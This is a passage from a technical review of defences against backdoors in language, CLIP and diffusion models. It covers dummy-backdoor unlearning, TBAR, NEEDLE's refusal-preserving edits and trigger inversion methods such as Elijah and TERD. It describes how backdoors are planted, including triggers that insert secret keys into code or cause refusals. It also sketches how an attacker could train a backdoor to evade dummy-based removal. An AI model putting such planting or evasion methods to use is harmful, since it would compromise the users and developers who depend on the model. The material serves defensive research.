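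*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier defence said to need no knowledge of the attacker's goal. It plants two dummy backdoors that share a neutral response, "What can I say", and uses an extra loss term to pull the final-layer activations for their triggers together. A second round of training then teaches the model to answer normally to either trigger. In one example, the attacker's trigger was "Current year: 2024" and made the model begin its answer with "Aha". On a film-review task, the method reduced the average attack success rate over three models and three kinds of trigger from 97% to 4.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

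Lin and colleagues explain this by overwriting. Planting the dummies is strong training, and they argue that it replaces the attacker's response with the dummies' response, so the later correction applies to all the triggers at once. On this account, the backdoors need not have much in common at the start, because planting creates the overlap. Planting would then serve a purpose, which it does not in the linear example. The main evidence is that the triggers cluster in the final layer but follow different paths in the middle ones. That fits overwriting, but triggers that now produce the same words would end up close together in the final layer anyway.

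If overwriting is the reason, the mismatched test by Iwahana and colleagues was unusually hard. They ran it only when the defender trains on a mixture of clean, poisoned and dummy examples, so the attacker's examples kept reinforcing the original response while the model learned the dummy. A defender who starts with a finished model plants the dummy after that reinforcement has stopped, which leaves more room to overwrite the original response. However, replacing "Aha" at the start of a film-review label is a much smaller change than replacing a full answer to a harmful request.

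BD-VAX gives each of its synthetic backdoors a different response, to average out anything specific to one goal. More variety helped against a refusal backdoor, where the remaining ASR was 41% with one pair of models and 11% with six. But in the paper's illustration, the attacker's response is "You are stupid!" and the defender's are similar insults such as "You are garbage!" and "You are trash!", which assumes the defender can guess the attacker's goal well.

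### An attacker who trains for dissimilarity

Both groups that studied transfer in 2026 acknowledge that an attacker could design a backdoor to share as little as possible with a dummy. Iwahana and colleagues did not test this, but they consider it difficult when the defender plants the dummy after receiving the model, since the attacker cannot know which trigger the defender will choose.

The attacker may not need to know which dummy trigger the defender will plant. The defence relies on different triggers for the same goal having similar backdoor directions, so the direction of one dummy roughly predicts those of the others. During training, an attacker could plant a few likely dummies and penalise similarity between their directions and that of the real trigger. This would probably also make the real trigger's direction differ from those of many dummies the attacker never tried. The penalty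 could not work in the last layers, which still have to produce the harmful response, but the attacker could apply it to the earlier layers, where the similarity already varies.

*Plato's Form* reports that its defence also worked against adaptive backdoors, but that defence suppresses components instead of unlearning a dummy. For dummy backdoors, the nearest evidence is the fixed sentences that Bouger and colleagues planted, which survived the removal of every other class although they weren't designed to. In the linear example, if an attacker moved the whole backdoor out of the shared part, the dummy trigger would have no effect on the delivered model, and planting and removing the dummy would leave the attacker's response at full strength.

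## Protecting useful behaviour that shares the backdoor's machinery

The alignment principle also requires unlearning to be orthogonal to what the model learned from the clean task. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the clean task is sorting pictures into ten classes, and one accuracy figure shows whether a repair has harmed it. The clean task of CLIP or a language model is everything it learned before the backdoor, including abilities that the defender never thinks to test. Even in classifiers, the defence of Zhu and colleagues lowered accuracy by almost 18 points when an attacker deliberately made the backdoor and clean features overlap.

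### Subtracting a backdoor from CLIP

The most favourable evidence comes from CLIP. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues remove backdoors by subtracting a task vector. Their method, TBAR, needs 1,500 to 2,000 examples with the attacker's trigger and target label. The defender fine-tunes the backdoored model on these examples, which strengthens the backdoor, and records the change in the weights:

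τ = θ_stronger − θ_B

The repaired weights are then

θ_U = θ_B − α · τ

For example, if the extra training moves a weight from 1.0 to 1.1 and α is 8, the repaired weight is 0.2. The defender chooses α by testing several values on a validation set. Gradient ascent also moves the weights away from the backdoor, but it recomputes its direction at every step and can drift into changes unrelated to the trigger. TBAR moves the weights along a single line, so the defender only has to choose how far to move them.

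The subtraction is harmless only if moving along τ leaves the outputs on clean inputs unchanged, a property called weight disentanglement. In the linear approximation, this means

g(x) · τ = 0 for every clean input x

This is stricter than the condition in Proposition 1, that τ is perpendicular to the total weight change from clean training. That total is a weighted sum of the clean inputs' gradients, so effects on different inputs can cancel. For example, if two clean inputs have gradients (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), their sum is (2, 0). The vector (0, 1) is perpendicular to this sum, but moving the weights along it raises the output for the first input and lowers it for the second.

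Abdelraheem and colleagues checked the property by splitting the weight change from poisoned fine-tuning into a trigger part and a clean remainder. They then counted how often adding one part changed the predictions on the other part's inputs. Such changes were rare over a wide range of strengths.

When given the real trigger, TBAR removed about 98% or more of the attack success rate in CLIP models fine-tuned as classifiers, and kept on average 96% of the backdoored models' clean accuracy. On ImageNet, for example, removing a patch backdoor reduced clean accuracy from 67.2% to 63.9%.

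In a harder test, the researchers repaired CLIP models poisoned through picture–caption pairs and also measured accuracy on datasets not used in the repair. After TBAR removed a patch backdoor, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, was 63.9%, practically the same as before. CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes on 100,000 clean pairs, reduced it from 63.8% to 48.4%. Fine-tuning on clean data can therefore harm a general model more than a targeted subtraction does, although this comparison covers only image classification.

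### What changes when the trigger is a reconstruction

A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to imitate it. Abdelraheem and colleagues used DECREE, an existing detector that searches for the smallest patch that gives all pictures nearly the same features. They added this patch to clean pictures, assumed the attacker's target was the ImageNet label the model then predicted, and ran TBAR on these imitation examples. The table shows ImageNet accuracy and the real trigger's ASR for the smaller of two CLIP models.

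| Trigger | Before repair | TBAR with the real trigger | TBAR with a reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 61.7%, ASR 84.5% | 59.3%, ASR 0.4% | 60.3%, ASR 0.3% |
| Noise blended into the picture | 61.4%, ASR 99.7% | 60.5%, ASR 0.1% | 55.6%, ASR 0.9% |
| Slight warp | 61.3%, ASR 93.1% | 60.1%, ASR 0.1% | 56.9%, ASR 0.6% |

The reconstruction worked well for the patch, which is the kind of trigger DECREE searches for. For the other two triggers, the ASR still fell below 1%, but accuracy was 3 to 5 points lower than with the real trigger. One reason is that the real trigger's ASR kept falling after the imitation had stopped working, so the researchers raised α for about ten more steps, provided the model kept 90% of its accuracy. When τ points less accurately along the backdoor, the defender has to move further, which changes the rest of the model more.

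The larger CLIP model lost less accuracy, but the patch backdoor still had an ASR of 15.3%, compared with 0.1% after a repair with the real trigger. DECREE did not detect BadCLIP, so the researchers could not attempt the repair that relied on its detection.

For a fourth trigger, faint stripes, the reconstructed patch made the backdoored model answer "television", although the attacker's target was "banana". The original CLIP gave the same answer, so the patch reflected an ordinary bias rather than the backdoor. Proposition 2 is meant to prevent this mistake. When the researchers compared the two models' scores, "banana" showed the largest increase in the backdoored model, and TBAR with that label cut the ASR from 99.0% to 5.4%. This comparison requires a clean copy of the model.

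Some backdoors build on weaknesses that the model had before any poisoning. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, study attacks on merged CLIP models, which combine the weights of several fine-tuned versions. In the strongest of these attacks, the attacker first optimises a patch to exploit a weakness in the public pretrained model. The researchers find that the weight changes from such attacks resemble one another, and propose weakening unknown backdoors by subtracting the vector of a simple white-square backdoor. Exactly reversing the attacker's training would restore the clean model, but the patch would still exploit the original weakness.

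### Language triggers and ordinary language choice

Backdoors in language models seem less separate from useful abilities. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies the Gaperon models' built-in backdoors, which switch English text to French or German. It examines whether a trigger uses the same attention heads as an ordinary French or German context.

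They used activation patching, which copies part of a model's activity from one run into another and measures the effect. To find the trigger heads, they ran the model on English passages followed by a fake Latin trigger. They then replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger and measured how much more likely the first word of a French continuation became. To find the ordinary language heads, they did the same with English and French contexts and no trigger. They compared the ten most influential heads from each search using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

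The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whereas chance would give a value below 0.01. With ten heads on each list, that range corresponds to three to six shared heads. The overlap is substantial, but in most cases at least half of the trigger's main heads were not among the main language heads.

Switching off the shared heads made the model worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and after an ordinary German context. A defender who removed those heads to disable the backdoor would also damage the model's German. Switching them off had no clear effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may make French a default for these models.

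A shared head can still carry separate signals, since its output is a long list of numbers. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model and describe three stages:

1. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads combine the pieces of the trigger at the last position of the prompt. No head contributes more than about 3% of the effect.
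2. The signal then passes through the middle layers. Classifiers that recognise French from the model's activations label the text as English for much of this stretch, although the signal is already there.
3. In the last layer, the MLP turns the signal into a preference for French words. This step accounts for about 62% of the effect.

Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal is orthogonal to ordinary French in the middle layers. If so, a repair there could remove the backdoor without affecting the model's French, while a repair in the last layer would affect both. But the evidence for orthogonality is indirect. A classifier can miss a signal that isn't orthogonal to the direction it uses, and the researchers found no stable direction for French in those layers to compare the signal with. Disrupting the last position of the prompt stopped the trigger at every layer, but sometimes made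 the model write nonsense. The researchers did not measure how much a repair would harm the model's French, and they call it an open question whether the two signals can be separated.

The early layers look like a better place to repair the model, because the activity there is specific to the trigger. When the researchers shuffled the trigger's tokens, none of the heads in layers 3 to 6 had a noticeable effect. But the ten strongest heads together carry only 20–25% of the signal, so switching off a few would not be enough. Training the model to ignore the trigger could change all the heads at once without having to suppress French.

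### Overlap with refusal

The useful behaviour at risk can be a safety measure. Kim and colleagues planted backdoors with three target behaviours in the 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3. One makes the model reply "You are stupid!", another makes it refuse ordinary requests, and the third makes it insert a secret access key into code. Each has two versions, one triggered by the word "BadMagic" and the other by a sentence that gives the current year.

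They then compared each backdoor direction with the activation directions that control whether the model refuses a harmful request. The table gives the BadMagic versions' average cosine similarity with the main refusal direction and with a group of four refusal directions.

| Target behaviour | Main refusal direction (Gemma, Qwen) | Four refusal directions (Gemma, Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.11, 0.29 | 0.40, 0.59 |
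| Secret key in code | 0.09, 0.07 | 0.19, 0.17 |
| Refusal of ordinary requests | 0.51, 0.66 | 0.62, 0.86 |

A larger group can only raise the similarity, but a random direction in a few thousand dimensions would reach only about 0.04 with a group of four. The refusal backdoor's overlap is unsurprising, since its target is a refusal. The insult backdoor may overlap because it also replaces a helpful answer. The key backdoor, which leaves the rest of the response helpful, overlaps least.

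Because of this overlap, removing a backdoor can also make a model less safe. When Kim and colleagues erased the direction for the BadMagic insult backdoor from Gemma, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 5.5%, but the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully rose by 14 percentage points.

### How NEEDLE protects refusal

Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, edits the weights without gradient training. It requires the trigger, but no clean model or poisoned data.

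The first step is to estimate the backdoor direction. The defender takes 100 ordinary prompts, adds the trigger to a copy of each, and lets the model respond to both versions. In each layer, μₒ is the average activation over the responses to the ordinary prompts and μₜ the average over the responses to the triggered ones. The difference δ = μₜ − μₒ still contains a part that points along the ordinary average, so the method removes that part:

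b = δ − (μₒ · δ / ‖μₒ‖²) · μₒ

It then scales b to length 1. Because b is perpendicular to the ordinary average, erasing b leaves that average in place. The average has to cover the whole response. Erasing a direction estimated from only the last token of the prompt left Gemma's attack success rate at 100%.

For the refusal backdoor, this comparison would mostly measure the difference between refusing and answering. The defender therefore puts the same normal response after both versions of the prompt, so only the trigger differs.

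Next, the defender builds the refusal subspace from 100 pairs of responses to harmful requests, where one response in each pair refuses and the other complies. The average difference between the two gives the main refusal direction, and three more directions capture the largest remaining variation among the pairs. The matrix R holds all four as perpendicular unit vectors. Erasing only the three extra directions in Gemma reduced refusals from about 95% to 27% of a set of harmful requests, while random changes of the same size reduced them only to 64–74%.

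The third step changes the weight matrices through which attention and MLP layers add their output to the model's activations. For such a matrix W, the edit is

W′ = W − u · (bᵀW) / ‖u‖², where u = b − R · (Rᵀb)

Here u is the part of the backdoor direction b that is orthogonal to the refusal subspace. The edit removes the output's component along b by changing the output only along u, so the output's components along the refusal directions stay the same.

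A three-dimensional example shows the difference. Let the first coordinate stand for refusal, so that R contains only (1, 0, 0), and let b = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Then u = (0, 0.8, 0) and ‖u‖² = 0.64. Suppose a layer outputs y = (2, 1, 3). Its component along b is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

| Edit | Calculation | New output | Component along b | Refusal coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (2, 1, 3) | 2 | 2 |
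| Erase b directly | y − 2b | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | 0 | 0.8 |
| NEEDLE | y − (2 / 0.64)u | (2, −1.5, 3) | 0 | 2 |

Both edits erase the backdoor component, but direct erasure also removes more than half of the refusal signal. NEEDLE keeps that signal but makes a larger change elsewhere, moving the output by 2.5 instead of 2. In general, NEEDLE's change is larger than direct erasure's by a factor of 1 / √(1 − s²), where s is the overlap between b and the refusal subspace. At an overlap of 0.86, it is about twice as large. If b lay entirely inside the subspace, u would be zero and no edit could erase the backdoor component while keeping the refusal signal.

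The last step corrects for effects that build up across layers. Each edit preserves the refusal coordinates that its own matrix would write from a given input, but earlier edits change the inputs. The defender therefore works upwards through the model, from layer 12 to layer 34 in Gemma. After editing a layer, the defender runs a set of harmful and harmless prompts and measures how far the four refusal coordinates have drifted from those of the unedited model. A regression predicts this drift d from z, the activations inside the MLP, by choosing the matrix C that minimises

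Σ ‖C · z − d‖² + λ · ‖C‖²

The penalty λ keeps the correction small. The defender then adds V · C to the MLP's output matrix, where V restores the refusal coordinates without restoring the backdoor component. In the example, V is (1, −0.75, 0). Adding a multiple of V changes the refusal coordinate by that multiple and leaves the component along b at 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

Removing the insult backdoor had raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 points. Protecting only the main refusal direction reduced that rise to 11.6 points, protecting all four directions reduced it to 6.7, and adding the correction reduced it to 5.8. Most of the benefit comes from widening the protected subspace from one direction to four. The correction changes the outcome on only six or seven of the 749 test requests.

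### Results against other defences

The table shows averages over six backdoors, first for Gemma and then for Qwen. Divergence is the per-token KL divergence between the repaired and backdoored models on clean prompts. The last two columns also compare the repaired model with the backdoored one. Overwrite fine-tuning trains the model on 100 general instructions with the trigger inserted and the normal answers kept.

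| Defence | ASR | Divergence | Change in benchmark scores | Change in harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE | 1.7%, 5.0% | 0.03, 0.11 | −0.5%, −0.7% | +4.0, −3.7 points |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 69.3%, 65.4% | 0.54, 0.57 | +0.8%, +2.0% | +1.4, −2.4 points |
| Overwrite fine-tuning | 29.4%, 29.6% | 0.50, 0.55 | +0.7%, +1.9% | +6.0, +3.4 points |
| CROW | 5.0%, 63.3% | 0.64, 0.38 | −14.8%, −4.5% | +19.8, +3.6 points |
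| BD-VAX | 37.6%, 27.8% | 0.73, 0.69 | +1.6%, +3.9% | +6.5, +1.4 points |

NEEDLE changes ordinary output far less than the other methods and has the lowest average ASR. It also reduced the ASR of an insult backdoor in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from 100% to 0.5%.

NEEDLE's advantage over overwrite fine-tuning, the only rival also given the trigger, is less consistent than the averages suggest. On the eight insult and refusal backdoors, overwrite fine-tuning left an ASR of at most 1% and beat NEEDLE in seven cases. Its average is high because it left 84–92% on the key backdoors. Those backdoors respond only when a prompt contains both the trigger and a request for code, and the attacker's training data included triggered prompts about other subjects with normal answers. Overwrite fine-tuning used general instructions, so it mostly trained the model to do what it already did correctly.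 NEEDLE estimated its direction from coding prompts, and overwrite fine-tuning might have done much better if it had used them too.

NEEDLE's advantage is clearer when the backdoor and the protected behaviour overlap. On the refusal backdoors, overwrite fine-tuning raised the share of harmful responses by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 points for NEEDLE. But NEEDLE left more of the backdoor in Qwen, with attack success rates of 11.5% and 15.5%. Some of the rise in harmful responses may be unavoidable, because a refusal backdoor can make the model refuse harmful requests more often even without the trigger.

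The safety results also vary widely between backdoors. Qwen's average fall of 3.7 points in harmful responses comes from one insult backdoor, where the rate dropped from 57% to 28%. Over the other five backdoors, it rose by 1.2 points on average. A repair can also preserve damage done by the attacker. Gemma with the other version of the insult backdoor, triggered by the year, responded harmfully to 64% of harmful requests before the repair and 67% after NEEDLE, but only 42% after fine-tuning on clean data. Complete unlearning would restore the clean model's refusals, whereas NEEDLE keeps refusal behaviour close to that of the backdoored model.

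Kim and colleagues leave open whether their repaired models would relearn the backdoor from a few poisoned examples. NEEDLE erases one direction in each edited layer and does not change the early layers. The model may therefore still detect the trigger, which would make relearning easier.

### Behaviours that nobody listed

NEEDLE protects refusal because its designers recognised that refusal was at risk. A backdoor that switches the output to French would require protecting different behaviour. Most of the average difference between French and English responses comes from the language itself, so erasing that difference could damage the model's ability to write French. The defender could add French to the protected subspace, or compare the same English response after triggered and untriggered prompts, as NEEDLE does for refusal backdoors. No published work has tested either approach on a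 language trigger. A style trigger poses the same problem, since the estimated direction would include the ordinary effects of the style.

Research on unlearning in general has produced many methods with a similar design. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) lists several that make the forgetting update orthogonal to the gradients or activations of data the model should retain. The simplest version takes the gradient g_f of the forgetting loss and removes its component along g_r, the gradient of the loss on the retained data:

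g = g_f − (g_r · g_f / ‖g_r‖²) · g_r

*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) works out what this guarantees. After a step of size η, the retained loss changes by approximately

−η · (g_r · g) + ½ · η² · gᵀHg

where H describes the curvature of the loss. The projection makes the left-hand term zero, but the other one remains, so larger steps can still do harm. The guarantee also covers only the average loss on the retained data. As with the two gradients that cancel in a sum, the model can get better at one retained task and worse at another.

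Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) describe a stronger form of protection in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*. They aim to remove several sets of data in turn without disturbing earlier removals, but the same mathematics could protect useful behaviour. They collect each layer's input activations on protected examples and summarise them by a set of directions V. Every weight change ΔW must then satisfy ΔW · V = 0. If V covers all of an example's activations, and every part of the model that training can change is constrained this way, the output on that example stays exactly the same, however large the training steps are.

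NEEDLE's basic edit instead satisfies Rᵀ · ΔW = 0, which protects four coordinates of a layer's output for every possible input. Belieni and colleagues protect the whole output, but only for a list of inputs. Their protection does not extend to paraphrases of the listed examples, and because they compress the activations in practice, the outputs for the listed examples can also change. They describe the data a defender retains as a proxy for what the model should keep.

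Listing every useful behaviour for protection would not solve the problem either. The repair cannot use protected directions, and a general model probably uses most of the available directions for something. A triggered prompt also contains ordinary text, whose activations would be on the list. If the trigger's own effect on the activations lies entirely within the protected directions, the repair cannot change the model's response to it.

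NEEDLE needs the trigger and the rule for inserting it, but scanners mostly recover only short fixed strings. An approximate trigger might be enough to estimate a useful direction, though the results on CLIP suggest that the approximation would reduce accuracy somewhat. Kim and colleagues suggest combining NEEDLE with trigger reconstruction, but have not tested this.

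## Noise triggers in diffusion models

A defender can adjust a diffusion model's starting noise gradually, which is not possible with text. The defender can also search for a noise trigger without a list of possible target images, because the trigger causes a measurable shift in the network's first prediction, and the size of that shift does not depend on which image the attacker chose. Trigger inversion is therefore more advanced for diffusion models than for language models. Removal has received less attention, and of the four main inversion methods, only the oldest, Elijah, also repairs the model.

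### How a trigger shifts the denoising process

Ordinary noising shrinks the picture slightly at each step and adds a little Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = √αₜ · xₜ₋₁ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

Repeating this t times leads to the training formula for xₜ given earlier, in which ᾱₜ is the product of α₁ to αₜ. The sampler, which generates the pictures, counts down from step T. Truong and colleagues give the reverse step as

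xₜ₋₁ = (1 / √αₜ) · (xₜ − (1 − αₜ) / √(1 − ᾱₜ) · M(xₜ, t)) + σₜ · z

Here M(xₜ, t) is the noise that the network predicts, z is fresh random noise, and σₜ sets its strength. In a common schedule of 1,000 steps, 1 − αₜ rises from 0.0001 to 0.02. The first step of sampling therefore subtracts only about 2% of the predicted noise.

An attacker who wants to plant a noise trigger r trains the network on a second noising process alongside the ordinary one. In BadDiffusion, an early attack, this process turns the target image x* into noise with the trigger added:

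xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x* + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε + (1 − √ᾱₜ) · r

By step T almost nothing of the target is left, and x_T is roughly ε + r. For the ordinary sampler to get from there back to x*, the network has to predict

M(xₜ, t) = ε + λₜ · r, where λₜ = √(1 − ᾱₜ) / (1 + √αₜ)

Truong and Le (2024) derived an equivalent formula for λₜ in *PureDiffusion* and noted that it depends only on the noise schedule, so λₜ is the same for every trigger and target. With the common schedule, λₜ is 0.50 at step T and falls towards zero by the end of sampling.

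An example with a single pixel helps explain why a value of one half is revealing. If the random noise in the pixel is 0.3 and the trigger adds 2, the network receives 2.3. An ideal clean network would treat the whole 2.3 as noise, because clean inputs at step T are pure noise.

| Network at step T | Predicted noise | Share of the trigger in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal clean network | 2.3 | All |
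| Network with a BadDiffusion backdoor | 1.3 | Half |

### Elijah: one denoising step

An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, search for a pattern τ that has this effect. If the defender averages the predictions over many draws of ε, the random part cancels and only the multiple of the trigger remains. The search therefore minimises

‖ average of M(ε + τ, T) − λ · τ ‖

The search needs no images because its inputs are Gaussian noise, and each draw takes one evaluation of the network. An and colleagues tried values of λ from 0 to 1 and chose 0.5 because it gave the best detection. The formula for BadDiffusion, which their appendix also lists, gives a shift of the same size at step T. However, the loss is also zero when τ is zero, because a network's average prediction for unshifted noise is zero. The search starts from random values between 0 and 1, but the loss does not prevent it from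 ending at τ = 0.

To decide whether the model has a backdoor, Elijah generates 16 images from noise with τ added. If they are nearly identical and free of visual noise, it flags the model. In tests on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, detection accuracy was close to 100%. These included latent diffusion models, which denoise a compressed version of the image, and score-based models, whose networks predict the direction towards more probable images instead of predicting the noise.

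### TERD: cancelling the unknown scale

The factor of one half does not fit every attack. Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, compare BadDiffusion with two others. In TrojDiff, the network learns to predict ε alone, with none of the trigger in the prediction, and a separate sampler takes care of the trigger. In VillanDiffusion, which works on more kinds of diffusion model, the attacker chooses how the shift grows. TERD covers all three with

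xₜ = a(t) · x* + b(t) · ε + c(t) · r

The defender knows a and b from the ordinary process, but only the attacker knows c between the start of noising, where it is 0, and the end, where it is 1. Mo and colleagues describe Elijah's value of 0.5 as a compromise between 1 for BadDiffusion and 0 for TrojDiff. But with the common schedule, their own formula for BadDiffusion gives 0.50, so Elijah's value suits BadDiffusion well and TrojDiff badly.

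TERD avoids the unknown scale by comparing two draws of noise, ε₁ and ε₂. If M₁ and M₂ are the network's predictions after the pattern τ has shifted each of them, the search minimises

‖ (M₁ − ε₁) − (M₂ − ε₂) ‖ − μ · ‖τ‖

Both predictions contain the same multiple of the trigger, so it cancels out regardless of its size. The second term rewards larger patterns, which stops the search from converging to zero.

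The noisy inputs also contain the attacker's image, which the defender does not have. TERD's first stage substitutes random noise for the image and uses only the noisiest 1% of steps, where the image has little effect. Its second stage runs a fast ten-step sampler on the current pattern and uses the result as an estimate of the attacker's image to refine the pattern. On CIFAR-10, the two stages together came closer to the real trigger than either did alone.

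The table shows the Euclidean distance between the recovered trigger and the real one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a distance of 20.7 means a typical error of 0.37 per value, compared with a typical size of 1 for the random noise.

| Attack | Elijah | TERD |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 32.9 | 20.7 |
| TrojDiff | 22.6 | 4.3 |
| VillanDiffusion | 43.0 | 30.0 |

The search took 11 to 24 minutes on one GPU, while training the models took 30 to 54 hours. TERD then flags a model if the recovered pattern is unusually large across the whole picture or in one region. It made no errors on CIFAR-10 or on two sets of face pictures. It also worked on score-based models and on consistency models, which generate a picture in very few steps.

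TERD's loss separates clean from backdoored models less sharply than these results suggest. An ideal clean network would treat any shift as noise, so M₁ − ε₁ and M₂ − ε₂ would both equal the pattern and cancel, whatever the pattern was. The loss's reward for larger patterns would then make the search report a large trigger in a clean model. Mo and colleagues found instead that the pattern shrinks almost to zero on clean models. TERD therefore depends on a flaw in real clean networks, which evidently respond erratically to noise with a shift absent from their training.

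### PureDiffusion: following the shift through several steps

Elijah checks the pattern only at step T. PureDiffusion uses the formula for λₜ to check later steps too, and minimises the average over ε and t of

‖ M(xₜ, t) − λₜ · τ ‖²

The input xₜ now comes from running the sampler from ε + τ down to step t, so the gradient has to pass back through every step in between. Because of the memory this takes, Truong and Le used only the first 10 of 1,000 steps. A defender who cannot calculate λₜ can measure it by planting their own trigger in a copy of the model and checking how strongly it shows up in the predictions. This dummy backdoor is only for measurement, and no unlearning follows.

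PureDiffusion compares its recovered patterns with Elijah's on ten pairs of trigger and target, planted in CIFAR-10 models with BadDiffusion. On average, Elijah's patterns produced the attacker's image 50% of the time and PureDiffusion's 89%, the same as the real triggers. The published rates are all multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from only 16 images. PureDiffusion's patterns were only slightly closer to the real triggers, at an average distance of 32.0 compared with 35.2 for Elijah's. As in Neural Cleanse, a pattern can work as well as the trigger without looking much like it.

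The extra steps help because a pattern can pass the test at step T without producing the target, as Elijah's pattern for a large stop sign did. Each prediction changes the input to the next step, so a pattern that keeps passing the test has to keep the sampler on the path toward the attacker's target. The extra steps do not show the trigger fading, because by the BadDiffusion formula about 99% of it is still in the input after 50 of the 1,000 steps.

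The successor, *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (Truong and Le, 2025), extends the search to the first 50 steps and adds a second objective. Like TERD's loss, this objective compares two draws of noise and requires the same shift in the predictions for both, but it does so along the sampler's real path. The table shows what each objective contributes.

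| Objective | ASR of the recovered trigger | Distance from the real trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Known scale over several steps | 92.8% | 29.8 |
| Agreement between two draws | 72.9% | 19.3 |
| The first, then refinement with the second | 93.1% | 18.3 |

The objective with a known scale finds a pattern that works, and comparing two draws moves that pattern closer to the real trigger. A 50-step search takes about 40 seconds on one GPU.

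Truong and Le chose harder triggers than earlier papers had, such as large stop signs and warning signs. Averaged over eight pairs of trigger and target on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Method | Standard diffusion models: ASR, distance | Score-based models: ASR, distance |
|---|---|---|
| Elijah | 56%, 34.2 | 58%, 33.0 |
| TERD | 36%, 30.2 | 50%, 27.2 |
| PureDiffusion's successor | 89%, 17.5 | 90%, 16.9 |

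On the standard models, TERD's patterns had an ASR above 93% for three pairs and zero for the other five. In detection tests with the harder triggers and BadDiffusion, Elijah identified 25% of backdoored models, TERD 12% and the new method 93%. Even on the attacks' default triggers, Elijah's accuracy ranged from 75% for BadDiffusion to 28% for VillanDiffusion, whereas An and colleagues had reported near-perfect accuracy. The new method's developers ran this comparison and picked the triggers, but Mo and colleagues also found that Elijah misclassified many models.

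For TrojDiff, Mo and colleagues put the trigger's share of the network's prediction at zero, while Truong and Le derive a positive scale for it. TrojDiff's sampler can subtract the trigger, so the network does not have to predict it, which favours zero. TERD was also slightly more accurate on TrojDiff's default triggers, with a distance of 4.9 against 6.0.

### How Elijah removes the backdoor

TERD stops at detection, after which a defender can reject the model or filter out suspicious noise. PureDiffusion lists removal as a third stage but does not implement it, and its successor also stops at detection. According to *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026), another defence, Diff-Cleanse, prunes the network channels it links to the backdoor. *Sealing The Backdoor* (2025) describes TERD and Diff-Cleanse as robust against noise triggers but of limited use against triggers in text.

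Elijah fine-tunes the model. It keeps a frozen copy M_f of the backdoored network and minimises

‖ M(ε + τ, T) − M_f(ε, T) ‖ + ‖ M(ε, T) − M_f(ε, T) ‖ + ordinary training loss

The left-hand term trains the network to predict the same noise when the pattern is present as the frozen copy predicts when it is absent. The middle term keeps the predictions for unshifted noise from changing. Without the frozen copy, the network could satisfy the left-hand term by changing its predictions for unshifted noise instead.

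The ordinary training loss was essential. With only the other two terms, 20 updates were enough to disable the attacker's trigger, but An and colleagues could then rerun their search and find a different pattern that still produced the attacker's image. So they added training on clean pictures, using either 10% of the original data or the same number of pictures generated by the backdoored model. Both removed the backdoor equally well. A classifier cannot generate its own training pictures. Training on clean pictures alone left the ASR near 100%.

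Across all the attacks, the full repair lowered the ASR by 99% on average. Picture quality, measured by a statistical distance between sets of generated and real pictures, worsened by 3% on average and by 17% for the score-based models. These figures cover the attacker's own trigger. An and colleagues do not report testing whether retraining the repaired models on a few poisoned pictures reactivates the backdoor.

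Like the corrected form of the alignment principle, Elijah's repair trains on pairs of the same noise with and without the pattern. But it does not try to align anything, since no term compares the update with the weight change that the backdoor made. Only the frozen copy and the clean pictures protect the clean task.

### What a clean model would do with shifted noise

In the one-pixel example, the ideal clean network predicts 2.3 and the backdoored network predicts 1.3. Elijah's repair trains the network to predict 0.3, which is the random noise alone. Complete unlearning means agreeing with a clean model, so the repair moves this prediction in the wrong direction. The backdoor halved the network's response to the offset, and the repair removes the other half. A target of ε + τ would match the ideal clean network, but none of these papers tests it.

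The problem is greater with TrojDiff. If its network already predicts ε alone when the trigger is present, the left-hand term of Elijah's loss would have almost nothing to correct when computed with the exact trigger. Elijah still reduced TrojDiff's ASR to zero, which may be because the pattern it recovers is usually not the exact trigger.

Real clean networks don't behave like the ideal one either. An and colleagues note that shifted noise usually makes them produce poor pictures unlike their training data. Matching a clean model exactly would therefore mean reproducing a malfunction. Most defenders would be happy with any harmless picture, because ordinary users have no reason to shift the starting noise. In inpainting, however, where the model fills in a missing part of a picture, the trigger can be in the picture the user supplies, and the correct behaviour is to fill the gap as usual.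 Elijah removed a backdoor of this kind and kept the model's inpainting almost unchanged.

### Whether the repair must cover every step

An and colleagues define their repair for all denoising steps but apply it only at step T to save computation. This also avoids amplifying the offset. The sampler divides by √αₜ at each step, so if the network ignored the offset throughout, the offset would grow by a factor of 1/√ᾱ_T. With the common schedule that factor is about 157, which would ruin the picture unless the sampler clipped extreme values. Later steps have to remove the offset, as an ideal clean network would, so ignoring the trigger cannot be the clean behaviour at every step.

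A repair that changed the model's response only at step T would not work either. The sampler subtracts only 2% of that step's prediction, so the input to the next step would barely change, and a backdoor still intact at the other 999 steps should still produce the target. Elijah probably succeeds because the same weights are used at every step, so training at step T also changes the response at later steps.

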